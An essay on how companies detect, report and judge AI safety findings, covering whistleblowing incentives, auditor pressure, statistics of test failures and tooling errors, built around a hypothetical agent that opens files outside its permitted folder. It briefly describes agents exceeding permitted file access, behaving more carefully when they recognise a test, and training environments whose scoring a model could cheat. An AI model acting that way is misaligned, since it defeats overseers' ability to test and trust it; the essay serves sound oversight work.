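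The company can also change the payoffs. If reporting harms her prospects by 5, silence is better for her until *p* reaches one half. If it harms them by 20, silence is better unless discovery is certain. If the company instead rewards her with 7 for a well-documented warning, reporting is better once *p* exceeds one tenth. An internal audit team that raises the chance of discovery from 20 to 40 per cent lowers the value of silence from 4 to −2, even if the team never examines this particular agent.

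People don't usually calculate the costs and benefits of reporting explicitly, but there is some evidence that they weigh them in a similar way. Keil, Tiwana and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions*, tested this idea with 159 experienced IT project managers. Many features of the situation appeared to affect the managers' intention to report mainly by changing how they saw the overall balance of benefits and costs.

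Paying employees to report bad news can weaken their incentive to work hard. In a 1997 model by the economists Steven Levitt and Christopher Snyder, a worker puts effort into a project and then privately learns whether it is likely to succeed. The company can get an honest warning by rewarding bad news, but the reward also makes failure less painful for the worker. If the company then cancels the project, it never sees the result that would have shown how hard the worker tried. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the company should sometimes let a project continue even after a warning that would otherwise justify cancelling it.

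Their conclusion does not easily apply to a safety problem, because continuing may harm people outside the company. The conflict is also weaker for an engineer who tests the agent than for one who built it. The tester does not need a bonus for shipping to test carefully. If her pay is the same whether or not the product ships, she gains nothing by staying silent, and the company can still reward the builders for a successful product.

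In his 1993 theory of "yes men", the economist Canice Prendergast described how a manager who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly may judge it by whether her conclusions match his own. She then has a reason to tell him what she thinks he believes. The team lead in the hypothetical case suspects the logger. If he says so before the engineer has finished her analysis, blaming the logger becomes the easiest way for her to look competent. He can avoid this by asking for her view first, or by having a second engineer examine the 6 runs without hearing his theory.

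### Pressure on auditors

Internal auditors have more formal protection than engineers, but they also face pressure. For a 2015 report, Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed 494 North American chief audit executives in many industries (Journal of Accountancy, *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity*, 2015). About 55 per cent said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), 49 per cent had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and nearly 32 per cent had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

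The second figure may matter most in an AI company, because an executive who keeps auditors away from the evaluations does not need to ask them to change a finding. Rittenberg also described pressure to keep findings from certain people so that those people could later deny having known.

A larger survey in the same year produced a lower figure. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, reports that 23 per cent of 10,055 internal auditors worldwide had at some time been directed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding or report. Another 11 per cent preferred not to answer. Unlike the North American survey, this one covered auditors of every rank, and junior auditors deal less often with chief executives. But among its audit chiefs, 29 per cent reported pressure, so rank explains only part of the gap. Differences in region, wording and willingness to take part may explain some of the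 rest.

In East Asia and the Pacific, only 15 per cent reported pressure, but 19 per cent declined to answer. Rittenberg suspects that some of those who declined had also been under pressure, so a low reported rate can mean that people are unwilling to report it.

Those who had been under pressure could name more than one source:

| Source of pressure | Audit chiefs | Audit directors and managers | Staff auditors |
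|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Internal audit department | 9% | 34% | 44% |

Staff auditors most often named their own department as the source of pressure. Rittenberg suggests some had raised unimportant issues or written up their findings badly, although the survey did not ask for reasons. An audit chief who expects the chief executive to object may also soften a report in advance, and her staff would experience this as pressure from her. An outsider who reads only the final report could not tell whether her changes had improved or weakened it.

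Reporting directly to the board gives auditors limited protection, since some audit chiefs in the survey said the pressure came from the board or its audit committee. Small teams also seem more exposed. In audit departments with fewer than ten people, 27 per cent reported pressure, and most AI companies that follow Schuett's advice on staffing would start with a department of that size.

Rittenberg acknowledges that some of this pressure is legitimate disagreement about facts. An operations manager who says an auditor has misread a log may be right. But when Rittenberg asked a smaller group why executives had wanted a finding changed, at least 70 per cent said the finding would have reflected badly on important operational managers, and few mentioned the misuse of company money. Auditors of AI systems can expect similar requests from managers who have done nothing dishonest but don't want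 to look careless.

### How a warning weakens on its way up

A warning can also weaken when nobody applies pressure. Suppose a report of the 6 runs passes through five people before it reaches the board committee. The engineer writes that in 6 of 400 runs the log shows the agent opening files outside its folder, and that nobody has yet tested the logger. Her team lead mentions a few runs with apparent access outside the folder, probably because of a logging fault. The head of evaluations lists a logging issue under investigation. The head of research describes testing as on schedule apart from minor tooling issues, and the person who prepares the committee's papers shortens this to "testing on schedule".

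Each person in this chain shortens the message for a busier reader and keeps the reassuring part because it sounds like the conclusion. Nobody lies, but the committee does not learn that anyone saw the agent leave its folder.

If a warning must pass through five people, and each independently passes it on intact with probability 0.9, the chance that it survives the whole chain is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Starting from this chain, raising each person's probability to 0.95 would increase the chance to 77 per cent, while cutting the chain to two people would increase it to 81 per cent. Adding a second, independent route of five people would instead increase it to 83 per cent, because each route fails 41 per cent of the time and both fail together about 17 per cent of the time.

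The second route helps less if the two routes share a person. If both begin with the same engineer, neither works unless she speaks up, and the combined probability falls to 79 per cent. If the same person also prepares the committee's papers for both, it falls to 75 per cent. An internal audit team that relies on the team lead's summary has a similar weakness, because it misses whatever he left out. The auditors need the logs, or at least the engineer's original report.

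Routes can also fail together when separate people face the same pressure. A release that everyone in the company is counting on might lower each person's probability of passing on a warning to 0.7. One route would then deliver the warning only 17 per cent of the time, and two routes 31 per cent, so the committee would miss most warnings when they mattered most. This is a good reason to run at least one route through people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release.

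The launch of HealthCare.gov, the United States government's health insurance website, is a non-AI case in which White House officials and Congress heard different accounts of a project. MIT Sloan Management Review recounts that outside consultants warned of many of the site's later problems in late March 2013, and that some high-ranking White House officials heard about their report in April. Yet some lawmakers said that Congress had heard as late as September that the $630 million project was on track. The site failed badly when it opened in October. The consultants' warning reached powerful people, but that did not ensure that they acted on it or told Congress.

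### What has helped people speak up

The best evidence supports changing how managers respond to bad news. In Park's experiment, a manager who asked for criticism and responded well to it did about 3.5 times as much to reduce the climate of silence as better structures and formal channels. When researchers asked members of a project managers' association what would affect their willingness to expose a failing project, trust in their supervisor had the strongest effect. Project managers who trusted their executive less also said they had given more biased updates on their own recent projects. That result is a correlation, and people who bias their reports may have other reasons to distrust their boss, but it is consistent with the experiment.

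In every review, a team lead can ask which runs went wrong before he asks whether the schedule is safe. If an engineer raises a false alarm in good faith, the lead should thank her in front of her colleagues, who will remember his reaction when they have findings of their own.

Formal channels had a smaller effect in the experiment, but a company can create one in a week, and it gives an engineer another way to report a finding if her team lead is the problem. Rewards may help some people more than others. Tan and colleagues compared 162 working professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore, in a study described in MIT Sloan Management Review. The Americans were more sensitive to the climate at work and responded more strongly to promised rewards for accurate reporting. A global company may need to test its reward scheme in each office.

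Closer auditing can make staff more defensive in what they report. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. On some projects, staff thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and useless, so they became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the staff more defensive still. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, such a reporting system can become almost impossible to repair.

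The study had no comparison group of projects without auditors, so it cannot show that auditing made reporting worse overall. The survey of 91 professionals suggests the opposite, because it linked weak controls to more bias. Both results may be right if staff accept controls they consider fair and resist auditors who seem to be looking for someone to blame. Schuett's advice that auditors also report which controls work well may help. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly recommends regular meetings where auditors and project managers discuss successes. It also advises executives to ask people at several levels about a project's status instead of relying on one report. These recommendations are sensible but untested.

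Evidence on how auditors under pressure get their findings reported is mostly anecdotal. Journal of Accountancy describes an audit chief at a large American retailer whose IT director wanted key findings deleted from a report on serious technical weaknesses. The audit chief got the findings reported and gave much of the credit to the quality of the audit work. Other audit chiefs settled such disputes by talking to the executive involved, which was easier when they already knew each other. Several stressed the value of agreeing in advance with the audit committee on what support it would give. An AI company's audit chief could seek that agreement before the first difficult release.

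An easy way to guard against softening is to attach the engineer's original wording to every summary. Managers may add their own explanations but may not remove her wording, and she sees the final version before it goes to the committee. The finding then no longer depends on five people each deciding to keep it. In the hypothetical case, the committee would read that the log shows the agent leaving its folder in 6 of 400 runs, followed by the team lead's reasons for suspecting the logger.

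## Reading an engineers' report without being a specialist

Even if an executive receives the engineer's exact words, she still has to work out what they mean. She cannot read the agent's code or test the logger, but much of a technical report is ordinary argument, which she can judge as well as anyone.

### What a manager can judge and what she must trust

Suppose this paragraph reaches her two weeks before the release:

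> We have finished testing the file agent. It passed 98.5 per cent of 400 runs. A small number of runs appeared to show access outside the folder, which we attribute to a logging issue. We are confident in the release.

The writer may believe every word of it. The executive can still notice that "98.5 per cent" is the same result as 6 failures in 400, but reads like a good exam mark. The writer has the exact figure but gives only "a small number". "Which we attribute to" presents the team lead's suspicion almost as a conclusion, although the paragraph mentions no test of the logger. "Complete" refers to the schedule, and the writer gives no reason for being "confident".

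The manager can also ask whether this report agrees with last month's, and whether the person who wrote it gains from the release. She probably knows more than the engineers about the consequences, such as what customers keep in their other folders.

She still has to trust that the harness gave the agent the tools it will have in real use, that the engineers tested the version the company plans to release, and that nobody threw out awkward runs. She doesn't have to rely on one person for all of this, because a second engineer can recount the failures from the raw logs in an afternoon. Finding out whether the agent or the logger caused the 6 runs takes technical work, and the executive should expect the report to describe it.

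### Why managers dismiss warnings

A manager can understand a warning and still carry on. Researchers who study failing software projects call this the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) discusses it as a possible reason why companies keep paying for such projects for so long.

Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, ran three laboratory experiments and a case study. Decision makers tended to treat bad news as irrelevant when the person reporting it did not seem credible and the risk of failure seemed low. They did so more often when they overestimated their control, when the workplace was highly political, or when reporting the news was not part of the person's job. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information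 Technology Project Escalation*, also found that the reporter's role and credibility mattered, and that men were more likely than women to ignore bad news. The engineer who noticed the 6 runs while looking for something else is therefore more likely to be ignored, because finding them was not her job. Her company could make reporting such things part of every tester's job.

The manager's opinion of the messenger matters even when the messenger's job is to report problems. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) tested this in two experiments with warnings from an internal auditor, published in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*. *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten* (Nuijten and Commandeur, 2016), a Dutch article on the same research, describes the experiments in detail.

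In one experiment, 200 students on information management courses read about a software project that was supposed to earn 60 million euros. An auditor had found large gaps in its testing and warned against continuing. Half of the students read that the auditor had a history of acting as a partner to project managers, and half that he had been an opponent. The wording of the warning also varied. One version said that stopping would earn 20 million, while continuing had a one-third chance of earning 60 million and a two-thirds chance of earning nothing. The other described the same outcomes as shortfalls from the plan: stopping would bring in 40 million less, and continuing had a two-thirds chance of bringing in 60 million less.

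Students who saw the auditor as a partner were less willing to continue (regression coefficient −0.38). Describing the outcomes as gains also made students less willing (−0.33). When the warning described the outcomes as losses, it made little difference whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent.

The other experiment used 134 executive master's students and varied how much control they felt they had, for example by placing the project's experts close at hand or far away. Feeling more in control made people more willing to continue (coefficient 0.36), and the auditor's reputation again mattered about as much (−0.34). Reputation mattered most to those who felt most in control. Nuijten and Commandeur also cite earlier research in which visible control systems made people feel more in control and take more risks. An executive whose dashboard is full of green indicators may therefore be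 less willing to hear about the 6 runs than one with no dashboard.

These were students reacting to a page of text, and none had to cancel a real project. The results still suggest that auditors should build good relations with managers before they have bad news to deliver. They also suggest that a manager who reads a warning should ask herself whether she would take it more seriously from somebody she liked.

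Seniority seems to make people worse at taking advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) begins with a survey of 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in work. Those who reported having more power at work got lower ratings from their co-workers for taking advice. A study of 63 undergraduates found a similar pattern in an estimation task.

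See and colleagues then varied how powerful people felt. They asked 254 adults to estimate the value of coins in three jars. Some participants then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Next, everyone saw another person's estimates, which were in fact the right answers rounded to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. Participants who wrote about having power moved 19 per cent of the way towards the advice, compared with 28 per cent for those who wrote about lacking it and 26 per cent for those who wrote about meals.

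In a final experiment, 126 undergraduates in a high-power and a low-power group estimated university tuition fees with advice of varying quality. The two groups were about equally accurate before the advice, but afterwards the high-power group was wrong by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group by $8,748. This difference is weak evidence, because it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.086).

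Suppose the executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent really left its folder, and the engineer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance. If the executive gave the engineer's estimate a weight of 19 per cent, her own would rise to about 21 per cent. A simple average would raise it to 40 per cent, and the engineer arguably deserves more than half the weight because she has read the logs.

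People who report bad news may also suffer for it personally. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues report 11 experiments in which people disliked those who brought them bad news, even when it resulted from a random draw that the messenger could not have influenced. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected, and weaker when the messenger clearly meant well. In Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it. They were also less inclined to back the challengers' ideas, partly because they saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal.

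An executive probably cannot talk herself out of these reactions, but she can have fewer of them by reading a finding before she learns who raised it and by keeping her opinion of it out of the engineer's next performance review.

### The warning at Uber

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed company executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were routinely damaged in accidents, nearly every other day in February, and that several of the human backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote. The Information, a technology news site, reported on the email that December.

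Five days later one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed the unit for assessing risk poorly, overseeing drivers weakly and failing to guard against driver complacency, and attributed all of these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division of its own and no dedicated safety manager.

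Miller's email was unusually easy for a non-specialist to read because it gave a count, a rate and a likely cause. An executive who knew nothing about sensors could have asked how bad the damage was, how often other companies' test cars hit things, and who was checking the drivers. Asking might not have saved Herzberg, since five days is a short time and the reported passages don't mention the software's inability to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. But Miller did complain about the drivers, and the driver was the last safeguard to fail in the crash.

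### What 6 in 400 means

The rate of 1.5 per cent is only an estimate, because another 400 runs of the same agent might easily produce 3 failures or 10. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For 6 failures in 400 runs, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.55 to 3.2 per cent. If the true rate were below 0.55 per cent, 400 runs would produce 6 or more failures less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were above 3.2 per cent, they would produce 6 or fewer about as rarely.

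At 10,000 runs a day, the expected 150 failures could be as few as 55 or as many as about 320. The company should plan for the upper figure as well as the middle one. If its staff can investigate 200 incidents a day, they can handle the 150 implied by the report's headline rate but not the 320 or so at the upper end of the interval.

Comparisons between two versions need the same caution. Suppose the agent left its folder in 2 of 400 runs in the previous version and 6 of 400 in the current one. An engineer could truthfully report that the rate has tripled, but if the two versions were equally prone to leave the folder, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29 per cent of the time. For the same reason, a fall from 6 to 2 is poor evidence that a repair has worked.

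The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for errors caused by a faulty logger. It assumes that the runs are independent of one another and that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the team changes the agent's settings, sees no failures in 100 more runs and reports that the problem is fixed. If the change had done nothing and the true failure rate were still 1.5 per cent, the chance of 100 runs without a failure would be 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it is not enough to justify releasing the agent.

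A quick way to read a clean result is the rule of three. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking which failure rate *p* would give a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be near 1 per cent, which would mean about 100 failures a day in a system that runs 10,000 times a day.

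| Test result | Observed rate | Rates compatible with it | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 400 | 1.5% | 0.55% to 3.2% | 55 to 320 |
| 60 failures in 4,000 | 1.5% | 1.15% to 1.93% | 115 to 193 |
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% | up to about 3% | up to 300 |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | up to about 1% | up to 100 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0% | up to about 0.1% | up to 10 |
| 0 failures in 30,000 | 0% | up to about 0.01% | up to 1 |

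To show that a serious failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a team needs about 30,000 runs without one. If that would cost too much or take too long, the report should give the limit the team did establish, and the company needs some other protection, such as software that blocks access to files outside the agent's folder whatever the agent tries to do.

All of this assumes that the test would detect a failure. If it catches only half of the times the agent leaves its folder, 300 clean runs are only as informative as about 150 runs of a perfect test, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Engineers can measure this by planting failures. For example, they can make a program open forbidden files 20 times and count how many the test reports. A manager can understand a result such as 11 out of 20 without knowing how the test works.

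The tasks may also be too easy. An agent that has everything it needs inside the folder has no reason to look elsewhere, so even 10,000 runs without a violation would reveal little about what it does when a file is missing. A test of the restriction has to include tasks that give the agent a reason to break it.

A capable agent may recognise that it is being tested. The files might have names like "document1", the customer might be called John Smith, and the task might be tidier than real work. If the agent behaves more carefully under those conditions, a clean test result doesn't show how it behaves with customers. Engineers can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though an agent may notice without writing it down. They can also build test tasks from real ones, with the customer's permission, and compare the results with logs from a small early release.

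### What an average can hide

The 400 runs might consist of 40 different tasks that the agent attempted ten times each. If all 6 failures came from one task, the agent failed that task 60 per cent of the time and never failed the others, even though its average failure rate was 1.5 per cent.

The average may also be a very poor guide to what will happen after release. That task made up one fortieth of the test, but similar tasks may make up a fifth of customers' work. If so, the agent would leave its folder in about 12 per cent of all runs, or 1,200 times a day. The 60 per cent figure comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The executive should ask for many more runs of that task before anyone discusses the average again.

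Failures also differ in seriousness. In five of the six failed runs, the agent might have opened an empty temporary folder, and in the sixth, a file of customers' passwords. The pass rate counts all six equally, so a report should describe the worst failure in plain words next to the rate. When there are only six failures, an executive can ask an engineer to explain each one, which takes less than an hour.

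### Effective challenge

Bank executives have long relied on mathematical models they could not have built. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, on the risks of such models. Its central idea was effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to change the outcome.

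According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this framework governed banks' practices until the regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and defines it in much the same terms.

The new guidance is less demanding of banks in other ways. It is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. The regulators also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, because they consider both new and quickly changing. Banks must work out suitable controls for these themselves. An article in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to resolve many of their concerns about AI alone. CRA's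 *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that the regulators plan to ask for information on both kinds of system. For now, even a bank that built the file agent would find no instructions for it in the guidance.

The principle is still useful because it shows what each person in the hypothetical company lacks. The engineer has the expertise but not the standing, and the reverse is true of the executive, so even sharp questions from her do not amount to effective challenge. She can, however, use her standing to support someone who has the expertise. She can pick an engineer from another team, give him the logs and a few days, and announce beforehand that the release will wait for his answer. If she calls him in only after confirming the date, he will still have the expertise and perhaps the independence, but he will find it much harder to change anything.

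Having a review team does not guarantee effective challenge, as a non-AI case at JPMorgan Chase shows. In January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The measure depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look safer. The bank lost more than $6 billion on those trades that year. In its 2013 report on the losses, the bank found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the business unit, and that they may therefore have been more willing to overlook the flaws.

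The reviewers had the expertise and sat outside the trading unit, but they apparently lacked the standing to make it wait. The executives could have become suspicious without reading the spreadsheets, because the new model roughly halved the measured risk while the traders were enlarging their positions. A sudden improvement that suits everybody deserves at least as much questioning as managers naturally give to bad news.

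The guidance also covers models that a bank urgently needs to use before anyone has finished checking them. The regulators recommend paying closer attention to such a model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and limiting or closely monitoring its use. An AI company could limit use in the same way by releasing the agent first to a few customers who keep nothing sensitive outside the folder.

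### Questions to put to engineers

In a good answer, the engineer usually gives numbers, admits gaps and refers to something the manager can ask to see. Bad answers are often friendlier and shorter. A fluent engineer can give an answer that has all the signs of a good one and is still wrong, so the manager should ask for the log or test result behind at least one answer and have a second engineer look at it.

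| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs failed, and what did you count as a failure? | "Six of 400. We counted any file the agent opened outside the folder, even if it changed nothing. All six logs are attached." | "It passed 98.5 per cent of the time." |
| How high could the real rate be? | "About 3.2 per cent, so 320 a day at the volume we expect. It could be worse if customers' tasks are harder than ours." | "It's 1.5 per cent, and that's being conservative." |
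| What did the failures have in common? | "They all came from one task, where a file was missing. We're running that task another 200 times." | "They're outliers." |
| How do you know the test would catch a failure? | "We planted 20 and it caught 19. We're looking into the one it missed." | "It's never missed one that we know of." |
| Could the agent tell that it was in a test? | "Possibly. It mentioned a test in 12 of the logs, so we're repeating those tasks with realistic files." | "It's software. It doesn't know anything." |
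| What would show that your explanation is wrong? | "A separate record of file openings. If it shows the same six, the logger was right. We'll have it on Thursday." | "It's almost certainly the logger." |
| What have you not tested? | "Folders that several people share. Sales thinks that's a fifth of the use." | "We ran the full suite." |
| Who on the team sees this differently? | "The engineer who found the runs thinks they're real. You should hear it from her." | "We're all aligned." |

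## Deciding whether an unexpected finding is a tooling error

The team lead in the hypothetical case thinks that the logger is at fault and that the agent never left its folder. This explanation suits him, but it is also a reasonable first guess, because AI tests are often faulty.

### How often AI tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about eighteen months to show how well their models write software. OpenAI, which had published the set, stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems audited had material faults. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16 per cent of the set was faulty.

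OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

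Some of the tests rejected correct work because it did not match details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that unfinished work could pass. A manager could have suspected faulty tests from the scores alone, because the best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent were sound, the models must have passed many broken ones.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the correction, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and left 338 in the set.

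These are all faults in test questions and grading, so the team lead cannot use them to estimate how often a logger records a file that the agent never opened. Error rates for safety evaluations are much harder to find, and no AI company appears to publish the share of its surprising safety findings that turned out to be tooling errors.

The nearest figure comes from training, where models learn partly by trial and error in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. It also reports that in some cases human reviewers had dismissed an automated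 warning as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

Even a small share of faulty test tasks can cause most of the unexpected findings. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and a faulty task gives an alarming result half the time while a sound one does so 1 per cent of the time, the faulty tasks will produce 50 alarms and the sound ones 9. About 85 per cent of the alarms will then be tooling errors. Engineers who have investigated many such alarms will have learned to suspect the tools, and they will usually be right.

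### What a repeat on a second harness can show

Suppose the company has kept a record of past surprises, and 80 per cent of them were tooling errors. Before any further test, the chance that the agent really left its folder is therefore about 20 per cent. The engineer now repeats the test on a second harness with a different logger. The repeat will show the effect 90 per cent of the time if it is real, and 10 per cent of the time if it is a tooling error.

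Imagine 100 findings like this one. Twenty are real, and the repeat reproduces 18 of them. Eighty are artefacts, and the repeat reproduces 8. So 18 of the 26 reproduced findings are real. Written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69 per cent.

If the repeat finds nothing, 2 real findings remain among 74, and the probability falls to about 2.7 per cent. The starting figure matters a great deal:

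| Past surprises that were tooling errors | Chance the finding is real before the repeat | After a successful repeat | After a failed repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |

A company's own record may overstate how many past surprises were tooling errors. If earlier teams closed findings as "probably the harness" without locating a fault, their guesses are included in the total. Of 80 past surprises labelled as tooling errors, perhaps only 50 had a fault that somebody demonstrated. An internal auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could count those in a day.

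The repeat also needs enough runs. If the agent leaves its folder in 1.5 per cent of runs, the engineer needs about 153 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. That many clean runs would lower the probability that the finding is real from 20 per cent to 2.7, but 50 clean runs would lower it only to about 12.

A second harness is a useful check only if it does not share the suspected part. If both use the same logger, the repeat will reproduce an artefact as readily as a real effect. The probability then stays at 20 per cent whatever the result, though the team may believe it has confirmed the finding.

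### How much doubt justifies a delay

A manager does not need to believe a finding in order to act on it. Let *q* be the probability that the finding is real, *C* the cost of a needless delay, and *L* the loss if the company releases the agent and the problem is real. Releasing now has an expected loss of *qL*. Delaying has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*, because the delay is needless only if the finding is false. If the finding is true, the company would have had to stop and repair the agent anyway. Delay is the better choice when

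*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to *q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a two-week delay costs $200,000 and a missed problem would cost $10 million, *L* is fifty times *C* and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. After the 6 runs, the probability that the problem is real is 20 per cent, well above the threshold. After one failed repeat it is 2.7 per cent, which is still above it. A second failed repeat on another independent harness would lower it to about 0.3 per cent, and the company could then reasonably go ahead.

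A team lead may therefore be right that "it's almost certainly the logger" and still have a poor reason to release. If he is 95 per cent sure, there is a 5 per cent chance he is wrong, which is more than twice the threshold.

The engineer can estimate *q*, and the executive can estimate *C* and *L*, which she knows more about. She should settle those two figures before she hears which product is in trouble, since anyone who wants to keep a release date will be tempted to underestimate the possible loss. *L* should also include harm to customers and strangers, even if the company would never have to pay for it.

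The 2 per cent threshold is for surprises as serious as a possible leak of customers' files. Most threaten much less and have a higher threshold, so a company with forty surprises a year need not lose two weeks to each. If two days are enough for a proper repeat, the company can pause for two days and then decide again. It can also release the agent but block its access to every file outside the folder. These measures are less disruptive than a two-week delay, so they are worth taking even when the doubt is smaller.

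### Unwelcome results get more checks

The calculation so far assumes that the team checks a finding once and accepts the answer, which people do not usually do with bad news. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, participants used a paper strip to test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Those whose strip indicated the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

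Rechecking is sensible, but it becomes a problem when the team stops at the first check that gives the answer it hoped for. Suppose each check has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a real finding as a tooling error, and the team drops a finding as soon as one check dismisses it. A real finding then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one check, a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, and about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four. With four checks, the team would lose most of its real findings, even though each check was fairly good and nobody acted dishonestly.

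Managers don't check welcome results this way. If the log had shown the agent staying in its folder in all 400 runs, nobody would have asked whether the logger was working. A company that checks only unwelcome results will find most of the tooling errors that make its systems look dangerous, but few of those that make them look safe.

The team can easily avoid stopping early by fixing the number of checks in advance and deciding how many must clear the finding before it is dropped. With four independent checks and a rule that at least two must clear it, a real finding survives 82 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if the team stops at the first check that clears it. If each check correctly clears an artefact 90 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 artefact in 200 still survives under this rule.

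### Blind analysis

Physicists have a stronger protection. In the *Nature* article *Blind analysis* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend hiding the result from researchers until they have finished the analysis. A computer program may shift the numbers by a secret amount or scramble the labels on the data. The researchers look for errors and commit to their methods before they see the true result, which they then accept.

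Hiding the number during checking works because people search hardest for mistakes when a number looks wrong and tend to stop when it looks right. If they cannot see it, they need some other basis for deciding when they have checked enough.

A company could blind the analysis of the 6 runs in an afternoon. A colleague outside the release team mixes the 6 logs with 24 ordinary ones, 10 in which she has deliberately produced the suspected logging fault, and 10 in which a program really did open forbidden files. She replaces the folder names with letters so that a reviewer cannot tell which folder the agent had permission to use. The reviewer marks each log as faulty or sound and signs the list before she reveals which is which. If he catches nine of the ten planted faults but finds nothing wrong with the 6 logs, the team lead's explanation becomes doubtful. If he marks all 6 as faulty and the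 logs of genuine openings as sound, the result supports that explanation.

The executive can arrange all of this without understanding the logs. She only has to choose the colleague and insist that the reviewer commit to a judgment first.

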